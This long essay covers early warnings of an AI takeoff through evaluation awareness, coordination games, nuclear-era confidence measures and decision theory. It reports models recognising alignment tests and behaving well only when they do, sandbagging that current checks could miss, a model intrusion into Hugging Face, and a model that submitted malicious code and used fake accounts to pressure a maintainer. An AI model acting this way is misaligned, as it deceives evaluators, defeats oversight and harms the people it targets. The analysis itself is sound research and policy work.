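AI models can respond to a test if they recognise it. This problem does not arise when a radar mistakes the moon for a missile, because the moon does not respond to the radar. In a research update of 16 November 2026 in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests. They often noticed that the setting looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a trap meant to tempt them into misbehaving.

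An alignment test can provide much weaker evidence if a dangerous model can recognise it. Suppose that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. A pass is then 2.4 times as likely from the safe model, so it is some evidence of safety. If the dangerous model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does, but otherwise still passes 40% of the time, its overall pass rate rises to 94%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and a pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

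A model could also distort capability tests by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. This would make progress look slower than it is, whereas tuning a model to the benchmarks makes progress look faster. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in early 2026, describes how the company looked for sandbagging. An older model graded a sample of transcripts for signs of deliberate errors or unhelpfulness, and a researcher read those it flagged. Anthropic also examined cases in which later versions of the model had scored much worse than earlier ones.

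Neither check found an explicit case of a model holding back, but both depend on the model revealing it, either in what it writes or through a visible drop in its scores. A model that held back slightly from the start and never mentioned it could pass both. There is no good evidence that current models do this to any large extent, but testers would find it difficult to prove that they don't.

### What readers made of the November assessment

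Informed readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic disagreed widely about what it meant. Cotra, who had not worked on it or seen the redacted evidence, called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if overall progress has doubled, researchers must have become far more than twice as productive.

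Cotra reasons that AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. If computing power grows as before, doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to advance three times as fast if it accounted for half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two-thirds. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or about 6 to 9 times. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 because AI may not have caused all of the change. She then raises her guess to about 10 because the easiest improvements are made first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

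Squaring makes the conclusion very sensitive to METR's estimate. With METR's figure of 1.4 from all developers' models, the same two steps give only about a threefold rise in labour, which is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring. The agreement with the staff's reports is weak support, because people have badly misjudged their own speed before.

Mowshowitz, who had long expected rapid progress, changed his mind only slightly. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time that their research was speeding up, and he thought readers who were now shocked should ask why they had discounted those statements. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Two people can reasonably change their views by different amounts in response to the same evidence if one had already taken most of it into account.

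Others doubt that results on well-specified tasks reveal much about real research. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks and wants much more work of that kind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those AI completes in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those it completes at Google. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing.

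These figures are evidence against forecasts that AI will soon carry out projects lasting years on its own. They are weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic, because a company can speed up its research by giving AI thousands of short tasks at once. Such a speed-up would stall if human judgement became the bottleneck. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, along with other material.

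## Why must a warning be shared, and does AI have a shared one?

METR's team and some of Anthropic's staff have read nonpublic evidence about the speed of AI research. If that evidence had convinced all of them that a dangerous acceleration was close, Anthropic could have slowed its own work, but its rivals would not have known why, and Anthropic could not have counted on them to follow. Some precautions are useful even if only one company takes them, such as moving staff to safety research. Others work only if several parties take them together, so each party has to consider what the others know and what they expect it to do.

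### Two companies and an unreliable channel

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how hard it can be to act together when messages sometimes get lost. Suppose the game's two players, called Lizzi and Joanna in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, each run an AI company and have to decide whether to stop a project. There is a 49% chance that such projects are dangerous. If they are and both women stop, each gains 2. A woman who stops alone, or stops when there is no danger, loses 4. Carrying on always yields 0.

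Only Lizzi can tell whether the danger is real. If it is, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer confirms that it has arrived, Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so sooner or later one does, and the exchange ends. Each woman then sees how many messages her own computer has sent and makes her decision.

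The argument starts with the shortest exchange and works upwards.

1. Lizzi's computer has sent nothing. She knows that there is no danger, so she carries on.

2. Joanna has received nothing. Either there is no danger (probability 0.51), or there is and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is 99% sure that there is no danger, so she carries on.

3. Lizzi has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). It is therefore slightly more likely than not, at 50.3%, that Joanna has received nothing and will carry on. Even if Joanna would stop in the other case, Lizzi can expect to lose about 1 by stopping, so she carries on.

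4. Joanna has received one message, confirmed it and heard nothing more. Either her confirmation got lost, which leaves Lizzi in the position described in step 3, or Lizzi's next message got lost. The odds are the same as before, so Joanna carries on too.

The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange, so neither woman ever stops. If the danger is real, there is a 60% chance that at least 50 messages in a row get through. By then both women know about the danger, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. Neither stops even then, although both would gain if they stopped together. They could do that if the danger were common knowledge, but no finite number of confirmations can make it so.

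Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and few real people would still hesitate after 50 confirmations. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the difficulty extends beyond two computers that reply to each other automatically. It remains when the messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet in public but never all at once.

### How much shared belief is enough?

People can often act together without strict common knowledge. Economists use a weaker standard called common *p*-belief. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common *p*-belief if each person thinks it has a probability of at least *p*, thinks it at least *p* likely that all the others think so too, and so on without end. Common 0.9-belief allows up to 10% doubt at each layer, while common knowledge requires certainty at every layer.

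Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced the idea in a 1989 paper. They showed that if *p* is close enough to 1, players can do nearly as well as they could with common knowledge. Oyama (2015) teaches their paper to economics students in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*.

How close it has to be depends on the stakes. If Lizzi thinks Joanna will stop with probability *q*, and the danger is real, stopping is worth

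2*q* − 4(1 − *q*)

which is positive if *q* is above two-thirds. In Rubinstein's game it never gets that high, because whoever sent the last message thinks it slightly more likely than not that it got lost.

Now suppose that Lizzi's computer sends a single message and nobody confirms it. Lizzi can be 99% sure that it has arrived. If she expects Joanna to stop on receiving it, she should stop too, for an expected gain of 1.94. If Joanna receives it, she knows that Lizzi will stop. They can act together because they have dropped the confirmations, each of which created a new doubt. But if each expects the other to ignore the message, both will carry on.

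A siren that everyone in town can hear works in a similar way. If each person has a 99% chance of hearing it, anyone who hears it can be 99% sure that a given neighbour has heard it too. A public signal can therefore achieve what a long private correspondence cannot, even one that contains much better evidence.

Larger groups need more confidence in each member. Suppose joint action fails unless everyone takes part, and each partner independently has a 95% chance of acting. A company with one partner can be 95% sure of success. With five partners the figure falls to 77%, and with ten to 60%, below the two-thirds that Lizzi needed.

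### How nuclear rivals shared what they could see

Schelling's two gunmen have the same kind of problem, because each would hold his fire if he were sure the other would too. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made several arrangements to give each other that assurance.

The most basic was a promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. Beginning with the agreements of 1972, their arms control treaties banned interference with "national technical means" of verification, a term that covers spy satellites and other ways of watching from a distance. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, also included the ban, according to *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026). Because each government had agreed to let its rival watch, it knew roughly what the rival could see, and the rival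 knew that it knew. Both also knew that deliberately blinding a satellite would be a breach.

A second arrangement was advance notice of missile tests. A test can look like the start of an attack, but a warning crew is less likely to misread a test it expects. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Such messages can go astray, as Lizzi's did. Norway gave notice of its research rocket in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew.

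Hotlines and permanently staffed risk reduction centres let each government ask about an event it did not understand. Drozdenko notes that neither arose as part of a formal treaty, so neither depended on New START.

The most ambitious arrangement was a joint warning centre in Moscow, where Russian and American officers would share data from their early-warning systems. The two countries tested the idea at a temporary centre in Colorado, which their defence ministers agreed to set up in September 1999 in case the change of date to the year 2000 disrupted military computers. *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* (Kozaryn, 1999) reports that American officers were to give Russian observers there missile warnings and real-time information about other potentially destabilising events. The Federation of American Scientists records that the temporary centre operated successfully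 over the new year.

Presidents Clinton and Putin signed the agreement for a permanent centre on 4 June 2000. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2000) refers to the need to "minimize the consequences of a false missile attack warning". The centre never opened. In a Fox News article from about 2001, a Pentagon official blamed Russia's insistence that the United States pay tax on the equipment and accept liability for the construction. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* later reported that cost-sharing and liability were still unresolved.

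The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, thought the centre would have been ineffective because Russian officers might not have believed American data. It preferred to help Russia improve its own satellites. The objection is serious because, although everyone in the room would have known what was on the screen, a Russian officer would still have wondered whether the Americans would display a real American attack. It is weaker for launches by other countries, which neither side would have had much reason to hide, so the centre could have been useful during an event like the Norwegian rocket launch.

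New START expired on 5 February 2026. The table shows what is left.

| Arrangement | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on interfering with monitoring satellites | Ended with New START |
| New START notifications and exchanges of data | Russia stopped them in 2023 and the United States followed; the duty to provide them ended with the treaty |
| 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches | Separate from New START; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
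| Hotline and risk reduction centres | Outside New START, so its end did not abolish them |
| Joint warning centre | Never opened |

Russia offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, and its foreign minister told parliament on 11 February that Russia was still observing them. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired. The offer did not include verification, so it would have done little to restore shared knowledge.

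Each side can still monitor the other without its cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the United States relied on its own technical means, not inspections, when it judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. But each side is now less sure what the other sees and how the other will interpret it.

Launch notices are now in dispute too. In February, TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* quoted a Russian military analyst who called it essential to keep exchanging them. In August, RIA Novosti's *US and 40 More Countries Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026) reported that the United States and 40 other countries had urged all states, especially the nuclear powers, to announce ballistic missile launches in advance. Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal and said it did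 not consider Russia one of the countries addressed, according to Vedomosti's *Foreign Ministry Calls US Appeals for Notice of Missile Launches Untenable* (2026). This does not show that Russia has stopped giving notice, because the ministry might equally have meant that Russia already does so under existing agreements.

### Smoke, alarms and embarrassment

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument depends on the same difference between having evidence and sharing it. He thinks people who see smoke under a door hesitate because they fear looking foolish, though they believe it is because they doubt there is a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, so if doubt were the cause, they would hesitate even longer when an alarm rang. Instead they leave, because the alarm lets them go without embarrassment.

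He draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, participants filled in questionnaires in a small room while white smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In a third version, three real participants sat together, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it became thick enough to make them cough.

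If three people reacted as independently as three people in separate rooms, at least one would report the smoke 98% of the time:

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98

The actual figure was three groups out of eight, or 38%. Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking the others' reactions, sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Embarrassment may not fully explain the result, because people in groups also took longer to notice the smoke, more than 20 seconds on average compared with about 5 for people alone. The experiment was small, but it found large differences.

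Bystanders are not always so passive. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular beliefs, cites a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. This is consistent with the smoke experiment, because a larger crowd has more people who might step in, even if each of them is less likely to. A fight is also much harder than a little smoke to mistake for something harmless.

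Yudkowsky thought early signs of dangerous AI were more like the smoke, and he expected them to stay arguable until the end. One reason is that machines tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that chess was easier than they had thought. After each new success, a sceptic can argue that the task was easier than it had seemed.

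He also argued that experts were waiting for signs that would come too late. Many said they would believe general AI was near once they could see how to build it, or once their own work stopped feeling difficult. But work at the frontier always feels difficult. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment probably makes people too slow to react, but she doubts that alarms solve this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, a participant surrounded by passive actors still stayed put. In another test, people heard an alarm and waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace adds that an alarm can hardly create common knowledge if everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms.

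This last point refutes the strict version of Yudkowsky's claim but not the weaker one. If people usually leave when an alarm rings, each can expect with high probability that the others will leave too, which is all that common *p*-belief requires.

Grace suggests that alarms mainly help by giving people something to point to besides their own judgement. Checking on a smell of smoke may make someone seem nervous, but it seems sensible if an alarm is ringing. Evidence can do this to different degrees, and there is already plenty about AI, such as surveys of worried researchers or a model that writes code. She thinks societies respond to most dangers without any alarm. Evidence builds up, people argue, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person to speak.

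Who is right depends on the response. A student who leaves the room alone risks a little embarrassment but escapes whether or not anyone follows. Safety research and many national laws are like this, so Grace's gradual process can produce them. An AI company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its customers and its lead without making the world much safer. It has a reason to wait for the others even if nobody in the company is embarrassed, so the lack of a shared signal matters more for a joint slowdown than for a fire.

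### Milestones that settled nothing

Yudkowsky's forecast has held up well on one point. AI has passed several proposed milestones, and experts still disagree about what they meant. At a conference before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, one of them named high scores on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where a reader needs common sense to tell what the pronoun refers to. Language models scored about 90% in 2019, and researchers then argued over whether the models had acquired common sense or only exploited patterns in the wording.

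Conversation was another candidate for a shared warning. Yudkowsky predicted that some experts would accept general AI as imminent only when a machine seemed intelligent to talk to. Many users have found chatbots intelligent to talk to since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but this has not produced agreement that general AI is imminent.

Companies have tried to avoid such arguments by setting thresholds in advance, but a threshold can only work as an alarm if people can agree on when a model has crossed it. OpenAI has promised to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it can build better controls. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought that a model might have reached that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By the end of that month, OpenAI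 had not confirmed whether one had. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed one of that company's thresholds, while Anthropic was less sure.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in was probably the closest thing to a shared alarm so far. At first, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, and OpenAI did not know about the attack, even though the attacker was on its own computers. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and notified law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

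OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, so nobody could dismiss it as speculation by outsiders. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. But these were one company's measures against a failure of control. The incident was not direct evidence that research was accelerating, and rivals had no obligation to respond.

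*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the other incident, which happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks, so a sceptic could blame the artificial conditions.

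The institute then reran the scenario, this time telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which makes it harder to argue that it attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so the drop could reflect either better behavior or recognition of the test.

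Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". In October it disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's own evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Like OpenAI's measures, the suspension made testing safer but did not limit the pace of development.

### The employees' statement

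On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reproduces the full text and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI abilities would rapidly outrun people's capacity to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

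Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Before it appeared, a worried researcher at one company could only guess how many people at the others shared the concern. Afterwards, the researcher could read the names and know that everyone else could read them too. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the statement's main value was in building shared awareness that coordination was needed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

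The list is weaker evidence about the views of people who did not sign. On the evening of publication, signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, by a count that Mowshowitz quotes. Those figures probably understate support, because many employees may not yet have seen the statement. A copy of the list from the same day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of whom (267) were anonymous. Some may have feared the judgement of colleagues or employers, as Yudkowsky would expect, but people also hide their names for other reasons.

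The signatories also disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the wording. He suspected that many readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that escape from tests, while signatories might mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous and thought it was deliberately so, because a more explicit text would have attracted fewer signatures. As a result, the statement created common knowledge that over a thousand insiders were worried, but much less about what worried them or when they would want to act.

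The statement has had some political effect. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. On 4 August, when the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He cited incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as proof that mandatory rules were needed.

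The sequence of events looks more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's. Axios traces growing pressure for government action from April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The break-in followed, and then the statement. When chief executives and chief scientists speak so openly, fear of looking foolish is probably no longer the main obstacle. The signatories blamed the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone.

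Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. If it is, a shared alarm won't help much, because each company does best by racing ahead whatever its rivals do. It would race even if everyone agreed about the danger, and only an enforceable agreement could stop it. Lizzi and Joanna are in a different position, because each would rather stop if she could count on the other to stop too. Many of the signatories seem to see their situation that way. A company that thinks uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone sees nothing to gain from winning the race, while one that expects to keep control may still want to win. A common signal could therefore achieve more if more companies believed the danger was real.

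### The September white paper

Two months later, on 28 September, some of the same companies' leading researchers made the case in more detail in a report by Chan, Winter and colleagues on a possible intelligence explosion. Its authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. In one of the report's scenarios, a year of progress takes weeks.

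Their names gave the idea more public credibility than a single company's warning would have had, because competitors had endorsed the same text. But they were describing something that might happen, and they stressed that limited computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. A careful forecast has to include such caveats, and a government that prefers to wait can cite them as reasons to do so.

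Other warnings competed for attention too. The law firm CMS (2026) describes a 13 July statement in which more than 200 economists, researchers and executives warned that AI could transform the economy much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. A minister who read all of these warnings might reasonably have asked which danger to deal with first.

The white paper was more specific than the employees' statement about what governments should do. It called for developers to report incidents, independent evaluators to examine their work, and governments to have ways of pausing some kinds of AI research. The employees had also made the last request in July. Mandatory reporting would also have helped warnings reach governments, which has to happen before officials in different countries can share them.

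## How should a rational observer update without a clear alarm?

A minister who has read the July letter, the September white paper and METR's November assessment still has to judge from ambiguous evidence how likely a dangerous takeoff is, and whether that justifies paying for precautions. This would be true even without the obstacles to acting as a group, if the minister did not mind looking foolish and could act without waiting for other governments.

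### What silence means

Suppose the minister initially gives a dangerous takeoff a 10% chance. The ministry watches an indicator, such as a sudden rise in benchmark scores, that goes off in 50% of cases where the danger is real and 30% of cases where it is not. These rates and all the other rates, costs and losses in the model below are illustrative.

Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the indicator would go off in 50 of those. It would also go off in 270 of the 900 safe cases. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of danger to about 16% (50 in 320), and silence would lower it to about 7% (50 in 680).

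A sensor as good as the missile-warning radar described earlier, which catches 99% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would raise the same 10% probability to 99% after an alarm and lower it to 0.1% after silence. Its silence cuts the odds about a hundredfold, while silence from the AI indicator cuts them by less than a third. "Nothing has happened yet" is a good reason to relax if a real danger would almost certainly have set off the sensor by now, but not if half of all real dangers would have set off no alarm.

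Some reassuring facts about AI are what one would expect whether or not future systems will be dangerous. One is that AI has directly killed few people so far. An analyst who extrapolated from those deaths would probably estimate a tiny probability of extinction, but titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such an estimate would describe today's AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

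Each quiet month counts fully as new evidence only if it is independent of the others. Twelve independent silent months would reduce the minister's 10% to 0.2%. But if the indicator is silent because companies keep their best models to themselves, it will probably be silent next month for the same reason, and the later months add very little evidence.

Expert reassurance can be uninformative too. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They achieved it two years later. Other people had said much the same when flight really was decades away. If experts are about as likely to say "fifty years" whether a technology is near or far, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1. But Yudkowsky chose his examples because the experts were wrong, and a fair estimate of the ratio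 would also need the forecasts that turned out right.

The effects of an alarm and of silence are linked. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two posterior probabilities average out to the prior:

0.32 × 15.6% + 0.68 × 7.4% ≈ 10%

Under the rule called conservation of expected evidence, anyone who would worry more after an alarm has to worry less after silence, even if only slightly. The rule also means that a minister who is certain to be more worried next year should already be more worried today.

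People on both sides of the AI debate can easily break the rule. Someone who takes a model's misbehaviour in a test as a sign of danger cannot also take good behaviour in the same test as a sign that the model is hiding something worse, because one of the two results has to be reassuring. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, but sceptics described by Toner and colleagues reply that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check. They may well be right, but a sceptic who would have expected AI to master the easy tasks whether or not progress plateaus cannot treat slow progress on them as evidence of a plateau.

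### When precaution pays

A probability does not tell the minister what to do until it is combined with costs. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. The precaution is worth paying for if the loss it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost, which means that the probability of danger, *p*, has to satisfy

*p* > *C* / *L*

If *C* is 5 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 5%. The minister should act at the original 10%, at 16% after an alarm and at 7% after silence. Since the decision is the same each time, the minister has no reason to wait for the indicator.

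If *C* is 10, the threshold is also 10%, and the minister has no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing, because acting costs 10 for certain and doing nothing has a 10% chance of losing 100. The indicator now helps. Acting only after an alarm costs 10 in 32% of cases, or 3.2 on average, and the minister still loses 100 in the 5% of cases where the danger is real but there is no alarm, which adds 5. The total is 8.2, a saving of 1.8. A radar-grade sensor would reduce the total to 1.1, a saving of 8.9.

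| Cost of the precaution (illustrative) | Best choice without a signal | Average saving from the weak indicator | Average saving from a radar-grade sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Act | 0 | 4.4 |
| 8 | Act | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| 10 | Either | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| 12 | Do nothing | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| 20 | Do nothing | 0 | 7.9 |

A signal is useful only if the threshold for acting lies between the probability after silence and the probability after an alarm. The weak indicator is therefore useful only for precautions that cost between about 7 and 16, while the radar-grade sensor is useful for almost any precaution that costs less than the catastrophe.

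The table assumes that waiting for the signal does no harm. Now let *h* be the chance that, if the danger is real, a response that waits for the alarm comes too late. The minister pays for the precaution when the alarm sounds, without knowing whether there is still time. With *C* at 10, relying on the weak indicator costs

8.2 + 5*h*

because 5% of all cases are real dangers that set off the alarm, and each late response loses 100. This is below 10 only if *h* is below 36%. With a radar-grade sensor, waiting pays until *h* reaches about 90%. If the precaution costs 8 instead of 10, waiting for the weak indicator stops paying at only 9%.

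Nobody knows what *h* is for an AI takeoff. METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared about a year after the acceleration it described. If progress had been fast enough to become dangerous within that year, a government that waited for the assessment would have responded too late.

### Adding up weak evidence

Many weak indicators can together provide strong evidence. Each independent indicator multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which for the illustrative indicator is 5/3 after an alarm and 5/7 after silence. If the minister watched ten such indicators and the danger was real, about five would go off, raising the probability of danger from 10% to 21%. If there was no danger, about three would go off, lowering it from 10% to 5%. With a hundred indicators, the probability would typically rise to 99.9% if the danger was real and fall to 0.003% if it was not. About 80 indicators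 would provide as much evidence of a real danger as a single radar alarm.

This works only if the indicators are independent. Suppose all ten go off. The probability of danger rises to 95% if they are independent, but only to 16%, as it would after one alarm, if they are the same measurement under ten names. In practice, indicators are usually in between. Suppose there are two, and half the time the second repeats the first. When both go off, the probability is 18%, whereas multiplying the two ratios would give 24%.

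Much of the evidence about AI overlaps in this way. The three measures in which Epoch AI found acceleration all lean towards programming and mathematics, so a change in how companies train models for those subjects could have moved all three. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July letter and helped write the September white paper, so an observer should not count the two as separate expert opinions. Overlap also makes the absence of alarms less reassuring. If ten independent indicators show no alarm, an initial probability of 10% falls to 0.4%, but if all ten repeat the same evidence, it falls only to 7%.

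A safer method is to estimate how probable the whole set of observations would be if the danger were real, and how probable it would be if the danger were not. This is harder than multiplying ten ratios, but it makes the observer think about what the observations have in common.

### Error rates for something that has never happened

Missile-warning crews learn how good their sensors are by watching thousands of real launches. AI observers have some idea how often an indicator goes off without a takeoff, because AI has passed many impressive milestones that no takeoff followed. They have no data on how often it would go off before a takeoff. Yudkowsky imagines having watched a thousand Earths go through similar histories. Statistics from those Earths might show whether a computer that wins at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before general AI, but nobody can tell from only one Earth.

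The missing figure, how often the indicator goes off in dangerous cases, matters a great deal. If the illustrative figure is 30% instead of 50%, the indicator is useless, because it goes off just as often when there is no danger. If it is 90%, an alarm raises the minister's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 25%, and silence lowers it to 1.6%. A quiet year could therefore be uninformative or very reassuring. A minister who thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely can use the average, 60%, but that figure is based on judgement rather than measurement.

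The probability of some other rare disasters is easier to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroid impacts. Nobody has recorded one large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them because size and frequency follow a regular pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable basis for estimating AI risk, where the unknowns include future technology and how governments will handle it.

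Toner and colleagues found a related problem when they asked what might hold AI research back. If nobody has hit a major bottleneck yet, there may be none, or there may be one that hasn't started to matter. An observer cannot tell which is true from past progress, although the two possibilities lead to very different futures.

### What is waiting worth?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a government deciding whether to preserve or develop land. If development is permanent and the government will later learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because it leaves both choices open. They called this benefit quasi-option value.

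OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that might be cleared for farming. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 in total if its ecological value turns out to be high, and 60 if it turns out to be low. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If high and low are equally likely, a government that decides today to keep the forest forever can expect 190. One that waits to learn the forest's value, then keeps it if the value is high and clears it if not, can expect 230. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if that is worth more than 230. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would set the threshold at 190, because it ignores the chance to wait.

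Waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still choose afterwards, as Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the minister's case, the 1.8 saved by waiting for the weak indicator is an option value. It is small because the minister learns little, and it disappears once *h* reaches 36% because the minister may no longer be able to choose by then.

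This reasoning applies to any step that is hard to undo, although it is often cited in favour of caution. If loss of control over AI would be permanent, that is an added reason to keep development slow enough to stop, but if regulation is also hard to remove, that is an added reason not to impose it too soon. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on emission cuts or undo the damage done while they wait. The two risks are not equal, though, because extinction is permanent, while a government can repeal a bad law, even if with difficulty.

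Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. But much of what researchers know about AI comes from building and using models, so a complete halt might cut off some of the information that was supposed to justify it. A pause is worth more if researchers spend it studying existing models.

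Winter and Bullock propose another way to keep options open: preparing for a fast response. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to hire experts, secure access to information and write flexible legal powers in advance. This takes years, so a government that begins only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. In the model, preparation lowers *h*. Cutting it from 50% to 20% is worth about 0.8 to a minister with the weak indicator and about 3 to one with a radar-grade sensor, who can better tell when to respond.

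### Where people start and who has to prove what

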